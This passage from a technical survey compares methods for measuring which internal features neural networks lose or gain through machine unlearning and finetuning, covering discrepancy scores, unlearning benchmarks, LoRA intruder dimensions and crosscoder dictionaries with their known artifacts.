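| (a) Two features forgotten | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 |
| (b) Four features added | 0 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| (c) One feature replaced | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| One feature grown from strength 1 to 6.46 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The one-way scores separate forgetting from learning. In case (a), losing half the features gives 0.71 rather than 0.5 because the score takes the square root, $\sqrt{2/4} = 0.71$. Rescaling a whole layer changes neither one-way score, since the reference layer's scale cancels and the other layer's strengths aren't used.

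The two-way score again does not show the direction of the change. A layer that replaces one feature with a new one of equal strength scores 0.71, the same as a layer that loses two features.

Squaring the strengths gives weak features very little weight. In the photograph example, losing the right-angle pattern (strength 4) gives a discrepancy of 0.24, while losing the water pattern (strength 16) gives 0.97. Squaring also usefully reduces the effect of stray variation. Adding 400 unrelated directions of strength 0.01 cut the inherited share in the regression example to 0.50, but it gives a discrepancy of only 0.10, even if $K$ is large enough to include them all.

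### How deleting data can add a feature

An unlearned network is usually compared with one retrained without the deleted data, though retraining takes too much compute to do routinely. Dolgova and colleagues prove that deleting even a tiny amount of data can give the retrained network a feature that the network trained on all the data lacks.

Each input contains a number $s$ and a pair of numbers $\tilde z$. The label $y$ is 1 or −1, and $z_1$ and $z_2$ are each 1 or −1 at random.

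| Group | Share of the data | Shortcut $s$ | Pair $\tilde z$ | Label $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retained | $1-\varepsilon$ | $cy$ | $\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,(z_1, z_2)$ | $z_1 z_2$ |
| Deleted | $\varepsilon$ | $cy$ | $\sqrt{1-\varepsilon}\,(z_1, z_2)$ | $-z_1 z_2$ |

The number $s$ is a shortcut, because it gives away the label in both groups. The pair contains an XOR feature: the label depends on whether the two signs agree, so neither number is informative alone. The XOR rule is reversed in the deleted group. The scaling makes the two rules cancel in the full dataset, where the average of $y\,\tilde z_1 \tilde z_2$ is

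$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon - \varepsilon\,(1-\varepsilon) = 0.$$

The network is small enough to solve exactly:

$$f = a s + \tfrac12 (u^\top \tilde z)^2 - \tfrac12 (v^\top \tilde z)^2.$$

The weight $a$ applies to the shortcut, and the difference of squares can represent the product $z_1 z_2$. Training starts with $a = 0$ and with $u$ and $v$ equal, with small length $\delta$. On the full data, the gradients for $u$ and $v$ are exactly zero, so $u$ and $v$ never change and the network never learns the XOR feature. Meanwhile, $a$ grows without limit.

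Without the deleted group, nothing cancels the XOR signal. If $G$ measures how far retraining has progressed, the strengths of the two features are

$$\lambda_{\text{shortcut}} = \frac{c^4 G^2}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad \lambda_{\text{XOR}} = 2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\delta^4 \sinh^2(2G).$$

The XOR strength eventually grows exponentially in $G$ because the gradients for $u$ and $v$ are proportional to their current size, so it overtakes the shortcut no matter how small $\varepsilon$ is.

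With 1% of the data deleted, $c = 1$ and $\delta = 0.1$, these formulas put the crossover at a training loss of about $10^{-321}$, which no real training run would reach. With $c = 0.1$, the crossover comes at an ordinary loss of about 0.009, but the deleted inputs are then about eight times as long as the retained ones. The construction proves that deletion can add a feature, since the XOR feature begins to grow as soon as retraining starts, but it doesn't show that a new feature would soon dominate after a small deletion in practice.

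Training the full network further doesn't always produce the same features as retraining. If we train it on random labels for the deleted data, the ratio of shortcut strength to XOR strength approaches $(1-\varepsilon)/2\varepsilon$, or 49.5 for a 1% deletion. Training on the retained data at the same time doesn't change this limit. Gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the deleted data, reaches the retrained ratio, but with some settings it takes almost as long as retraining.

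### Eight unlearning methods

The main experiment used ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k (a larger version of ImageNet) and finetuned on CIFAR-100. Dolgova and colleagues deleted one class from each of the 20 superclasses, which removed 20% of the training data, and applied eight unlearning methods. The retrained networks started from the same ImageNet weights, so retraining meant finetuning again on the remaining 80 classes. In this experiment, retraining lost about as much as it gained.

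To see whether missing features matter, Dolgova and colleagues froze each network and trained a new final layer to classify the flowers in Flowers-102. They computed the discrepancy on the flower photographs, using the retrained networks as the reference. The last column of the table shows accuracy on CIFAR-100 test images after training a new final layer on the retained classes.

| Network | Missing features | Flowers-102 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
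|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.000 | 90.29% | 70.8% |
| Influence unlearning | 0.050 | 89.69% | 70.3% |
| Representation unlearning | 0.079 | 85.61% | 70.4% |
| LTD | 0.099 | 85.49% | 68.1% |
| SalUn | 0.134 | 80.40% | 67.4% |
| Finetuning on retained data | 0.139 | 79.62% | 66.7% |
| NegGrad+ | 0.144 | 84.44% | 68.8% |
| AMUN | 0.151 | 78.00% | 66.7% |
| Random labels | 0.160 | 75.46% | 66.6% |

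Across the eight methods, the correlation between missing features and flower accuracy is −0.89. But the CIFAR-100 accuracy in the last column correlates with flower accuracy at 0.90, and measuring it requires no feature matching. Both measures may just reflect how much each method damaged the network, so the table alone doesn't show that the missing features caused the drop.

A low one-way discrepancy also doesn't mean that unlearning worked. The full network, before any unlearning, scored 0.049 and reached 89.71% on flowers. Influence unlearning changed this network so little that accuracy on the deleted classes stayed at 100%. The resulting network kept the features that unlearning should have removed, along with nearly all the others.

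A relearning test can expose leftover features. Dolgova and colleagues froze each network again and trained a new final layer on the retained data plus half of the deleted images, then measured accuracy on all the deleted images. This time they used the two-way discrepancy, because missing features and features that should be gone can both affect relearning. Methods with a larger discrepancy differed more from retraining, except for influence unlearning and the full network, which formed a separate cluster.

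Representation unlearning shows why such a test is useful. It came closest to retraining in ordinary accuracy, scoring 2.8% on the deleted classes and 70.6% on the test set, while retraining scored 0% and 70.8%. But it had the largest discrepancy on the deleted images and one of the largest gaps after relearning. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (Gao, Unal and colleagues, 2026) similarly finds that after unlearning, hidden features often still separate the classes well, and that many methods appear to succeed mainly because the features and the final layer are no longer aligned.

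### Adding and removing features

To test whether mismatched features cause these differences, Dolgova and colleagues changed the features directly. They paired each unlearned network with the retrained network that had the same seed, and used two operations:

- **Removal.** Subtract a surplus component's contribution from the unlearned layer. Its response becomes zero for every image, and all the other components stay as they were.
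- **Injection.** Take the activations of a missing component from the retrained network and add them to the unlearned layer as an extra column.

When they combined the two, an injected feature could take over the direction of a removed one. They corrected a quarter, half, three quarters and then all of the discrepancy, and trained a new final layer each time.

For networks unlearned with SalUn, injecting the missing features recovered most of the lost accuracy on Flowers-102 and on a dataset of pet photographs, while injecting random features did not. In the relearning test, removing surplus features and injecting missing ones brought accuracy much closer to that of the retrained networks. Removing the same features but injecting random ones helped less. Results for LTD, AMUN and NegGrad+ were broadly similar. With AMUN, however, injecting random features moved relearning accuracy further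 from that of the retrained networks, while injecting the missing ones moved it closer.

The random control is weaker than it looks because each random feature is a weighted sum of the unlearned network's own activations, so it gives a linear classifier no new information in the transfer tests. The targeted features come from the retrained network. The results show that this network contains useful information that the unlearned one lacks, but perhaps any of the retrained features would have helped. A stricter control would inject retrained features that already count as matched under the score.

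The same operations would suit finetuning. One could inject the missing pretrained features into the finetuned layer and check whether a probe for the old task regains accuracy, or remove the new features and check whether accuracy on the new task drops.

### Threshold, group size and strength

The matching threshold is more lenient than it looks. One network's patterns are at right angles to each other, so the squared correlations between any pattern and the 75 patterns of another network sum to at most 1. By the 90th-percentile rule, an average of 7.5 of those 75 correlations reach $\gamma_{\text{corr}}$. This means $7.5\,\gamma_{\text{corr}}^2 \le 1$, so $\gamma_{\text{corr}}$ is at most 0.37 and $\gamma$ is at most 0.73. A component therefore never needs to share more than 53% of its variance with a reference feature to count as a full match.

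Dolgova and colleagues doubled the clustering threshold because, without this, many moderately similar components counted as full matches and the scores bunched together. They also wanted the discrepancy between two independent groups of retrained networks to be small. Other multiples changed the values but preserved their general relationship with flower accuracy.

Group size affects the score because the score uses only the best match among all the networks. With 20 networks and 75 components each, a reference feature is compared with 1,500 components, and it counts as recovered even if it survives in only one network. In a test with groups of 10, 20 and 30, larger groups of retrained networks scored as closer to each other. The overall pattern stayed the same, but the scores of individual methods could shift.

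The comparison does not penalize changes in strength once the patterns match. Dolgova and colleagues therefore separately compared the strengths of the full networks' ten strongest features. They found large differences for several methods, sometimes much larger on the deleted images than on the test set. But a feature that fades enough to drop out of the $K$ strongest may suddenly count as missing.

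The results also vary with the task. With ResNet-56, a convolutional network, the general pattern held both for deleted classes and for a much smaller deletion of 4.64% of the training images, which showed sea animals against blue backgrounds and plants against green ones. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, most methods stayed close to the full network. The differences between them were so small that Dolgova and colleagues advise against ranking the methods there.

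The ResNet-56 results also show why one retrained network is a poor reference. Separately retrained copies had fairly low CKA with one another, and networks unlearned with AMUN were as similar to the chosen copy as another retrained copy was, or slightly more so. *AI Engram* (2026), which judges unlearning by CKA, accounts for this by treating the similarity between retrained networks as a realistic upper limit.

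Researchers disagree about whether unlearning should reproduce the features of a retrained network. *Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers* (2026) finds that unlearning does not necessarily make a network more similar to the retrained one, as measured by CKA, and concludes that successful unlearning doesn't require the same internal representations. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues that when a network has been trained in several stages, retraining is an ill-posed target for methods that only make local updates. Finetuning avoids this dispute because its reference is the actual pretrained network.

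### One pretrained network and one finetuned copy

With only one pretrained network and one finetuned network, there are no recurring features to group and no variation between seeds to set a threshold from, so each pretrained component has to serve as a reference feature.

Looking for the best single match is risky when features have nearly equal strength. Suppose a layer has two such features and finetuning keeps both. A slight change can still rotate the principal components by 45 degrees, so that each old component correlates at 0.71 with both new ones. With $\gamma = 1$, the discrepancy is then 0.71 in both directions, although the layer has neither lost nor gained a feature.

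We can avoid this by adding up the squared correlations instead of keeping the largest. If $r_i$ is the sum of $(u_i^\top v_j)^2$ over the finetuned layer's $K$ strongest components, the missing part is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sum_i \lambda_i^2\,(1 - r_i)}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}},$$

which is 0 for the rotated pair and still 0.71 in case (a). This is a simple modification, not a published measure. It amounts to the regression score with squared strengths as weights, except that limiting the finetuned layer to $K$ components leaves less room for chance matches. With 75 components and 10,000 images, an unrelated pattern would have an expected $r_i$ of less than 0.01.

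Another option is to finetune the same pretrained network several times with different seeds, which usually takes far less compute than repeating the pretraining. The discrepancies between these copies show how much they can differ by chance. Averaging the scores over the copies would be better than keeping the best match, because a feature that only one copy retained should not count as safe from forgetting.

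In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) make a one-way comparison between the weights of a pretrained language model and those of its finetuned version. They split each weight matrix into singular vectors, the matrix counterpart of principal components. If one of the ten strongest vectors after finetuning has a low cosine similarity with every pretrained vector, they call it an intruder dimension. They test both ordinary finetuning and low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the pretrained weights fixed and adds a trainable update built from two thin matrices. LoRA often produced intruder dimensions, while ordinary finetuning almost never did.

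They also scaled down the intruders, a form of feature removal. This made the models noticeably better at predicting pretraining text, with little loss on the new task. So some of the forgetting came from strong new directions interfering with old abilities that the network still had. A measure of missing features alone would not detect this interference.

The best-match problem is worse for weights. The pretrained vectors of a square matrix normally span the whole space, so an intruder is always a combination of old directions. An equal mix of 4,096 of them has a cosine of only 0.016 with each. Adding up the squared cosines wouldn't help, because the sum would always be 1. *VeFA* (2025) adds that reordering a network's units can change these cosines without any forgetting, and compares whole subspaces instead. Reordering isn't a problem for response patterns, which don't depend on the order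 of the units.

The cutoff for an intruder is also a choice. One can calculate how large an update must be before an intruder appears, instead of calibrating the cutoff on many trained copies. Xie and Alanwar (2026) do this in *The Intruder Threshold* using the singular values of the pretrained matrix, assuming the update points in a direction unrelated to the old ones. They tested the formula on 18 LoRA updates by scaling each up and down until one of the ten strongest vectors had a cosine below 0.5 with every pretrained vector.

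The prediction was within a factor of two for 82% of layers. Giving every layer the median threshold measured for its own update did about as well, at 83%, but that requires running the scans first and can't show which layers are most at risk. Real updates usually produced intruders at strengths 1.2 to 1.5 times lower than predicted, so trained updates do not behave quite like random ones.

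## Sorting features with dictionaries trained on both networks

Directional scores estimate how much of a layer finetuning removed or added, but they don't identify the features involved. Matching principal components comes closer, but a layer has at most as many components as units, and one component can blend several properties. In 2024, Lindsey and colleagues introduced the crosscoder, a large dictionary of features trained on the activations of both networks at once. It can have more entries than the layer has units, and each entry is meant to capture a single property. An entry can belong to the pretrained network, the finetuned network or both.

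### One dictionary for two networks

A crosscoder rebuilds each layer's activations by adding up a small number of dictionary entries. For an input $x$, let $h^{\text{pre}}(x)$ and $h^{\text{fine}}(x)$ be the activations of the pretrained and finetuned layers. An encoder takes both as input and gives each entry $j$ a single activation $f_j(x)$, which is zero for most entries. Two decoders then rebuild the layers:

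$$\hat h^{\text{pre}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{pre}} + b^{\text{pre}}, \qquad \hat h^{\text{fine}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{fine}} + b^{\text{fine}}.$$

Each entry therefore has one activation but two decoder vectors, one for each network. The direction of a decoder vector shows how the feature is spread across that network's units, and its length shows how strongly the network encodes the feature. The vectors $b$ are constant offsets.

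Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, give the original training loss as

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \tfrac12\|h^{\text{pre}} - \hat h^{\text{pre}}\| + \tfrac12\|h^{\text{fine}} - \hat h^{\text{fine}}\| + \mu \sum_j f_j(x)\big(\|d_j^{\text{pre}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{fine}}\|\big).$$

The first two terms measure the reconstruction errors. The last term, an L1 penalty, charges each active entry for the length of its two vectors, and $\mu$ sets the price. If an entry helps rebuild only the finetuned layer, its pretrained vector adds cost without reducing the error, so training should shrink that vector to zero. The relative decoder norm uses this to sort the entries:

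$$\Delta_j = \frac12\left(1 + \frac{\|d_j^{\text{fine}}\| - \|d_j^{\text{pre}}\|}{\max(\|d_j^{\text{fine}}\|, \|d_j^{\text{pre}}\|)}\right).$$

Minder and colleagues compare a base language model with its chat version. They call entries with values from 0 to 0.1 base-only, from 0.4 to 0.6 shared, and from 0.9 to 1.0 chat-only, and leave entries between these ranges unlabeled. Base-only entries are candidates for features that finetuning removed, and chat-only entries for features it added.

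The next table shows what an ideal dictionary, with exactly one entry per feature, would give for the four-feature example.

| Change | Base-only | Shared | Finetuned-only | No label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Two features forgotten | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| (b) Four features added | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| (c) One feature replaced | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| One feature grown from strength 1 to 6.46 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
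| One feature shrunk from strength 1 to 0.01 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The length of a decoder vector follows the feature's amplitude, which is the square root of its strength. A feature therefore counts as base-only if its strength falls to 4% or less of the original, and as shared if it keeps at least 64%. Unregularised regression scored the shrunken feature in the last row as fully retained, but here it counts as lost.

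### How an old feature can look new

Minder and colleagues identify two faults in the L1 loss that can make an old feature look new. In one, which they call Complete Shrinkage, the penalty removes a network's decoder vector for a feature even though the network has that feature.

In an invented example, suppose both layers encode a feature in the same direction, with amplitude 0.4 before finetuning and 1 after it. The entry's activation is 1, $\mu$ is 0.1, and the rest of the dictionary leaves an error of size 2 in each layer, at right angles to the feature. Including the feature in the pretrained reconstruction would lower the error from 2.04 to 2.00, which would reduce the loss by about 0.02 but add a penalty of 0.04, so training sets the pretrained vector to zero. In the finetuned layer, the feature reduces the error enough to outweigh the penalty, and training gives it a vector of length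 0.59. The relative decoder norm is then 1, whereas the true amplitudes would give 0.8.

The second fault, Latent Decoupling, splits one shared feature into two entries. Suppose the feature has activation $\alpha$ and a decoder vector of length 1 in each network. A single shared entry has a penalty of $\mu\alpha(1+1)$. A base-only entry and a chat-only entry, both with activation $\alpha$, reconstruct the same activations with the same total penalty, $\mu\alpha(1+0) + \mu\alpha(0+1)$, so minimizing the loss does not favor either solution. In the four-feature example, a layer that finetuning did not change could appear to have lost four features and gained four.

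### Testing whether a new feature was already there

Latent scaling checks a chat-only entry directly against the pretrained activations. Minder and colleagues take the entry's finetuned vector and find the multiple of it that best fits those activations over many inputs:

$$\beta_j^{\text{pre}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \big\|\beta f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{fine}} - h^{\text{pre}}(x_i)\big\|^2.$$

They compute $\beta_j^{\text{fine}}$ in the same way from the finetuned activations and take the ratio $\nu_j = \beta_j^{\text{pre}}/\beta_j^{\text{fine}}$. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the finetuned network, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both.

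They repeat the test on separate parts of the activations to tell the two faults apart. The error ratio uses the part that the rest of the dictionary does not rebuild, which contains the feature after Complete Shrinkage. The reconstruction ratio uses the rebuilt activations, which contain the feature if another entry represents it. An entry passes if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. The error ratio is 0.4 in the shrinkage example and the reconstruction ratio is 1 in the decoupling example, so both entries fail.

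An intermediate ratio is ambiguous. If a feature is either fully on or off, $\beta$ is its amplitude multiplied by the probability that it is present when the entry is active. A ratio of 0.4 could therefore mean that the pretrained network always encoded the feature at 40% of its current amplitude, or at full amplitude on 40% of the inputs.

### L1 and BatchTopK on a chat model

Minder and colleagues trained crosscoders on the middle layer of Google's small language model Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, using a mixture of web text and conversations. The L1 crosscoder produced 3,176 chat-only entries, most of which failed the test. Their error ratios reached about 0.5, and many of their reconstruction ratios were as high as those of shared entries.

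They also found 109 pairs of one chat-only and one base-only entry whose decoder vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.9. The entries in some pairs often activated together, as expected from Latent Decoupling. But in 60% of the pairs, the two entries activated mainly on different inputs, which suggests that the two networks sometimes represent a concept the same way and use it in different contexts.

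The alternative they recommend, BatchTopK, removes the penalty on vector lengths. For a batch of $n$ inputs, it keeps only the $nk$ largest values of $f_j(\|d_j^{\text{pre}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{fine}}\|)$ and sets the other activations to zero. A weak decoder vector can now remain nonzero if it reduces the error at all. Splitting a shared feature also now has a disadvantage, because the two entries take up two of the $nk$ places.

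Both crosscoders had about 100 entries active at a time. The BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only entries had error ratios near zero, and their reconstruction ratios did not overlap with those of shared entries. Minder and colleagues also compared the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only entries with the same number of BatchTopK entries, chosen for having the highest relative decoder norms. At every threshold they tried, more of the BatchTopK entries passed.

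To test whether the entries affected behaviour, they added selected entries to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's later layers, and compared the next-word predictions with those of the real chat model. For the early words of a reply, the half of the BatchTopK entries with the highest relative decoder norms closed 50% of the gap between the models, and the other half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the half with the highest norms did no better than the other half. When they ranked the L1 entries by latent scaling instead, the top-ranked half did nearly as well as the best BatchTopK half.

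Many of the BatchTopK entries were also easy to interpret. One responded to false statements by the user, and another responded far more strongly to a question about when the model had been scared than to one about when people are scared.

BatchTopK is also biased, in favor of entries that both networks use. An entry that reduces the error by 0.6 in each network reduces the total by 1.2, so BatchTopK chooses it over an entry that reduces the error by 1.0 in only one network. Minder and colleagues tried choosing the active entries separately for each network. This produced more chat-only entries, but it also increased Latent Decoupling and did not increase the number of entries that passed the test.

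Their tests focus on chat-only entries and leave base-only ones largely unexplored, so the evidence is better for new features than for lost ones. The same test would work in reverse, by fitting an entry's pretrained vector to the finetuned activations.

### Reserving entries for each network

The dedicated feature crosscoder addresses the bias towards shared features by dividing the dictionary before training. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) reserves some entries for network A and some for network B, and leaves the rest shared. Network A's activations can only use A's entries and the shared ones, and likewise for B.

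The design was tested on artificial activations built from 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which were exclusive to one network or the other. It recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder, especially when the dictionary had fewer entries than there were concepts. It also usually produced more false positives, which were either shared concepts in a reserved entry or entries that matched no concept. All the designs learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, but the delay was shorter with reserved entries.

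Jiralerspong and Bricken then compared two separately trained language models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. No ground truth exists for real models, so they trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's and used it to translate each entry's decoder vector. They added the original vector to one model's activations and the translated vector to the other's as each generated text, and a third language model rated how similar the effects were. The effects of reserved entries more often did not carry over. The standard crosscoder's most extreme entries fell into two groups, one of which carried over almost perfectly.

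The standard crosscoder may have done worse partly because even its most model-specific entries were not very specific to one model. Jiralerspong and Bricken define the relative decoder norm as $\|d_A\|/(\|d_A\|+\|d_B\|)$, so Minder and colleagues' cut-off of 0.9 corresponds to about 0.83 on this scale. The 500 entries that leaned most towards Llama had a median of 0.88, at which the Qwen vector is still about 13% as long as the Llama vector.

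A dedicated crosscoder sets an exclusive entry's vector for the other network to zero by design, so the vector's length is not evidence that the other network lacks the feature. The exclusive label therefore needs an outside check. Jiralerspong and Bricken say that most entries labelled exclusive do not capture a meaningful difference in behaviour, and they recommend using the method to find candidates to test. They had not known to look for one such candidate, a feature in another model, GPT-OSS-20B, that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text.

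It is unclear whether the design helps with finetuning. In preliminary comparisons of base models with finetuned versions, Jiralerspong and Bricken found what earlier work calls "mirror features", and they leave the cause for future research. One reason to expect trouble is that if finetuning adds only a few features, thousands of reserved entries have no exclusive features to represent, and training may fill them with copies of old ones.

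### Side effects of unlearning and finetuning

A list of changed features could point to side effects that nobody thought to test for. *Reviving Your MNEME* (Kassem, Shi and colleagues, 2025) introduces MNEME, a system for this purpose. It trains a BatchTopK crosscoder on general text, without access to the finetuning data. A language model describes each changed entry from the passages that activate it most and assigns the description to a subject, such as chemistry.

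In the first test, Kassem and colleagues made three language models unlearn hazardous knowledge about biology, chemistry and computer security. They then checked whether the subjects on MNEME's list were the ones where the models' scores had dropped on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark. They reported an accuracy of 92% to 98%, compared with 47% for choosing subjects at random.

The results of a second test are less convincing. It used a model finetuned to write insecure code, which also begins to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. MNEME's accuracy is 68.2% in the main table but 50% in the introduction. The table also lists a precision of 100% and a recall equal to the accuracy, which normally happens only if every subject counts as affected. In that case, listing every subject would have scored 100%.

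Kassem and colleagues' main observation about forgetting is that the decoder vectors tended to get shorter as unlearning went further, and the models did worse on the task. They take this to mean that unlearning progressively suppresses or removes features of the base model.

That is plausible, but a change in the overall size of the activations could also shift the whole distribution. Minder and colleagues saw this in the opposite direction, when larger activations in the chat model moved even the shared entries to the right. Bringing both layers to a common scale before training would help separate the two explanations.

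MNEME also uses latent scaling to grade entries as strengthened, weakened or unchanged, but its printed formula scales each network's own decoder vector. If a feature has halved in amplitude, its finetuned vector is already half as long, so both networks can get the same coefficient. The original test avoids this by fitting the same vector to both networks.

Kassem and colleagues report that further training on samples with high activations partly reversed the side effects, which is the most direct evidence that the list points to real damage.

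### Rotated and weakened features

A feature can survive finetuning in a form the network no longer reads correctly, so the labels "lost", "shared" and "gained" are too coarse. Masip and colleagues describe forgetting as a combination of rotating and scaling a feature's vector. A crosscoder provides the feature's vector in each network, but the relative decoder norm compares only the vectors' lengths, so it misses rotation.

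Whether a changed feature remains easy to read depends on the other features in the layer. Masip and colleagues measure this with allocated capacity:

$$C_i = \frac{(\phi_i^\top \phi_i)^2}{\sum_j (\phi_i^\top \phi_j)^2},$$

where $\phi_i$ is the vector of feature $i$ and the sum includes feature $i$ itself. Capacity is 1 if the vector is at right angles to all the others, and it falls as they overlap. The table shows the effect of finetuning on an invented layer with two features, whose vectors start at length 1 and at right angles.

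| Change | Capacity of first feature | Capacity of second feature | Relative decoder norm of first feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both vectors rotate together by 90° | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| First vector rotates to 45° from the second | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| First vector shrinks to half its length | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| First vector rotates to 45° and shrinks to half | 0.33 | 0.89 | 0.25 |

The first row shows only readout misalignment, since the directions have changed but the layer has lost nothing. The relative decoder norm is 0.50 in the first two rows, the same as for an unchanged feature. With two features, a linear map could still recover both in every row. In a layer with more features than units, overlap adds noise that no linear readout can fully remove.

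A feature can cause forgetting even when it grows stronger. In their toy model, Masip and colleagues trained on successive tasks that used the same features in the same way. The feature vectors became about 44% longer, and CKA stayed high. Performance with the original readouts still fell by 21%, because they had been trained on a weaker signal, while a newly trained probe lost almost nothing. When the tasks used the features in opposite ways, the vectors also grew by about 44%, but the features became harder to separate, and a new probe lost 16%.

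Masip and colleagues followed real features in a small vision transformer, which they trained on five pairs of CIFAR-10 classes in turn, beginning with dogs and trucks and ending with airplanes and ships. Each pair was a separate task with its own head. They trained one crosscoder on all five training stages of the network, so each dictionary entry had five decoder vectors, and they tracked the five most important entries for each task.

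Near the output, the vectors of these entries mostly became shorter as training continued, while overlap changed little. But the vectors grew longer after the second task, probably because the first two tasks relied on similar features. In the two earlier layers examined, features gained capacity. Overlap mattered more when all the classes shared one head.

Masip and colleagues also built new heads from the later decoder vectors to correct for rotation. Accuracy recovered on the first task but only marginally on the others, so they concluded that fading was the main cause of forgetting.

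This conclusion depends heavily on the crosscoder. The loss Masip and colleagues give still penalises the length of decoder vectors, which can make a weakened feature look weaker than it is. They do not report a latent-scaling check. The new heads came from the same decoder vectors, so an error in the dictionary would affect both results. A linear probe trained directly on the activations would have been an independent test. Masip and colleagues call the results preliminary.

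A feature that fades in one layer may also remain available in another. One last-layer feature, which apparently responded to flat surfaces such as floors, was important for the first task but had faded by the fifth. A middle-layer feature that responded to much the same thing was important for the fifth task.

### Dictionary size, chance and missing variation

The number of entries on a list depends on the size of the dictionary, so it is not a count of features. Kassem and colleagues used about 100,000 entries, 32 times the number of units in the layer. Smaller dictionaries produced broad entries such as "statistics", while the large one separated narrower ones such as "statistical significance". The loss of one broad feature could therefore appear as several base-only entries in a larger dictionary. The vision transformer study used only 192 entries for 128 units, so its entries may blend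 several features.

Chance also affects which features a crosscoder finds. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained five dedicated crosscoders on Llama and Qwen, three with different random seeds and two with fewer reserved entries. All five found a Qwen feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Four found a Llama feature for American exceptionalism, and only two or three found each of the narrower features about Chinese politics. A feature's absence from one run is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks it.

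The training data determine which features the dictionary can find, so a crosscoder for the satellite classifier should train on both satellite images and ImageNet photographs. It may still miss rare features, because a feature that appears in one image in 100,000 hardly affects the average loss.

The shared activation creates another limit. Suppose the pretrained layer already had a feature for parallel lines, and after finetuning the same direction also responds to ploughed fields. A single activation cannot describe how both networks use that direction, so the crosscoder may add a finetuned-only entry with the old direction. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot distinguish this change in use from a new feature. Comparing the directions of exclusive and shared entries would at least identify cases where this may have happened.

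A list also doesn't show how much of the layer changed. One could estimate this by adding up the variance that the base-only entries contribute to the pretrained layer. In case (a) of the four-feature example, these entries in an ideal dictionary would account for half of the variance, matching the retained share of 0.50. With real dictionaries the sum is approximate, because entries overlap and don't capture all of the variance. The crosscoders that Jiralerspong and Bricken trained on Llama and Qwen explained about 82% of the variance, so about 18% does not appear on any list.

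What the dictionary fails to capture can affect behaviour. Minder and colleagues replaced the base model's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction of the chat model's activations, leaving the base model's reconstruction error in place. This closed 59% of the gap between the two models' predictions over full replies. They then kept the base model's reconstruction and added only the chat model's reconstruction error. This closed slightly more of the gap, so the error mattered at least as much as all the features the dictionary had captured.
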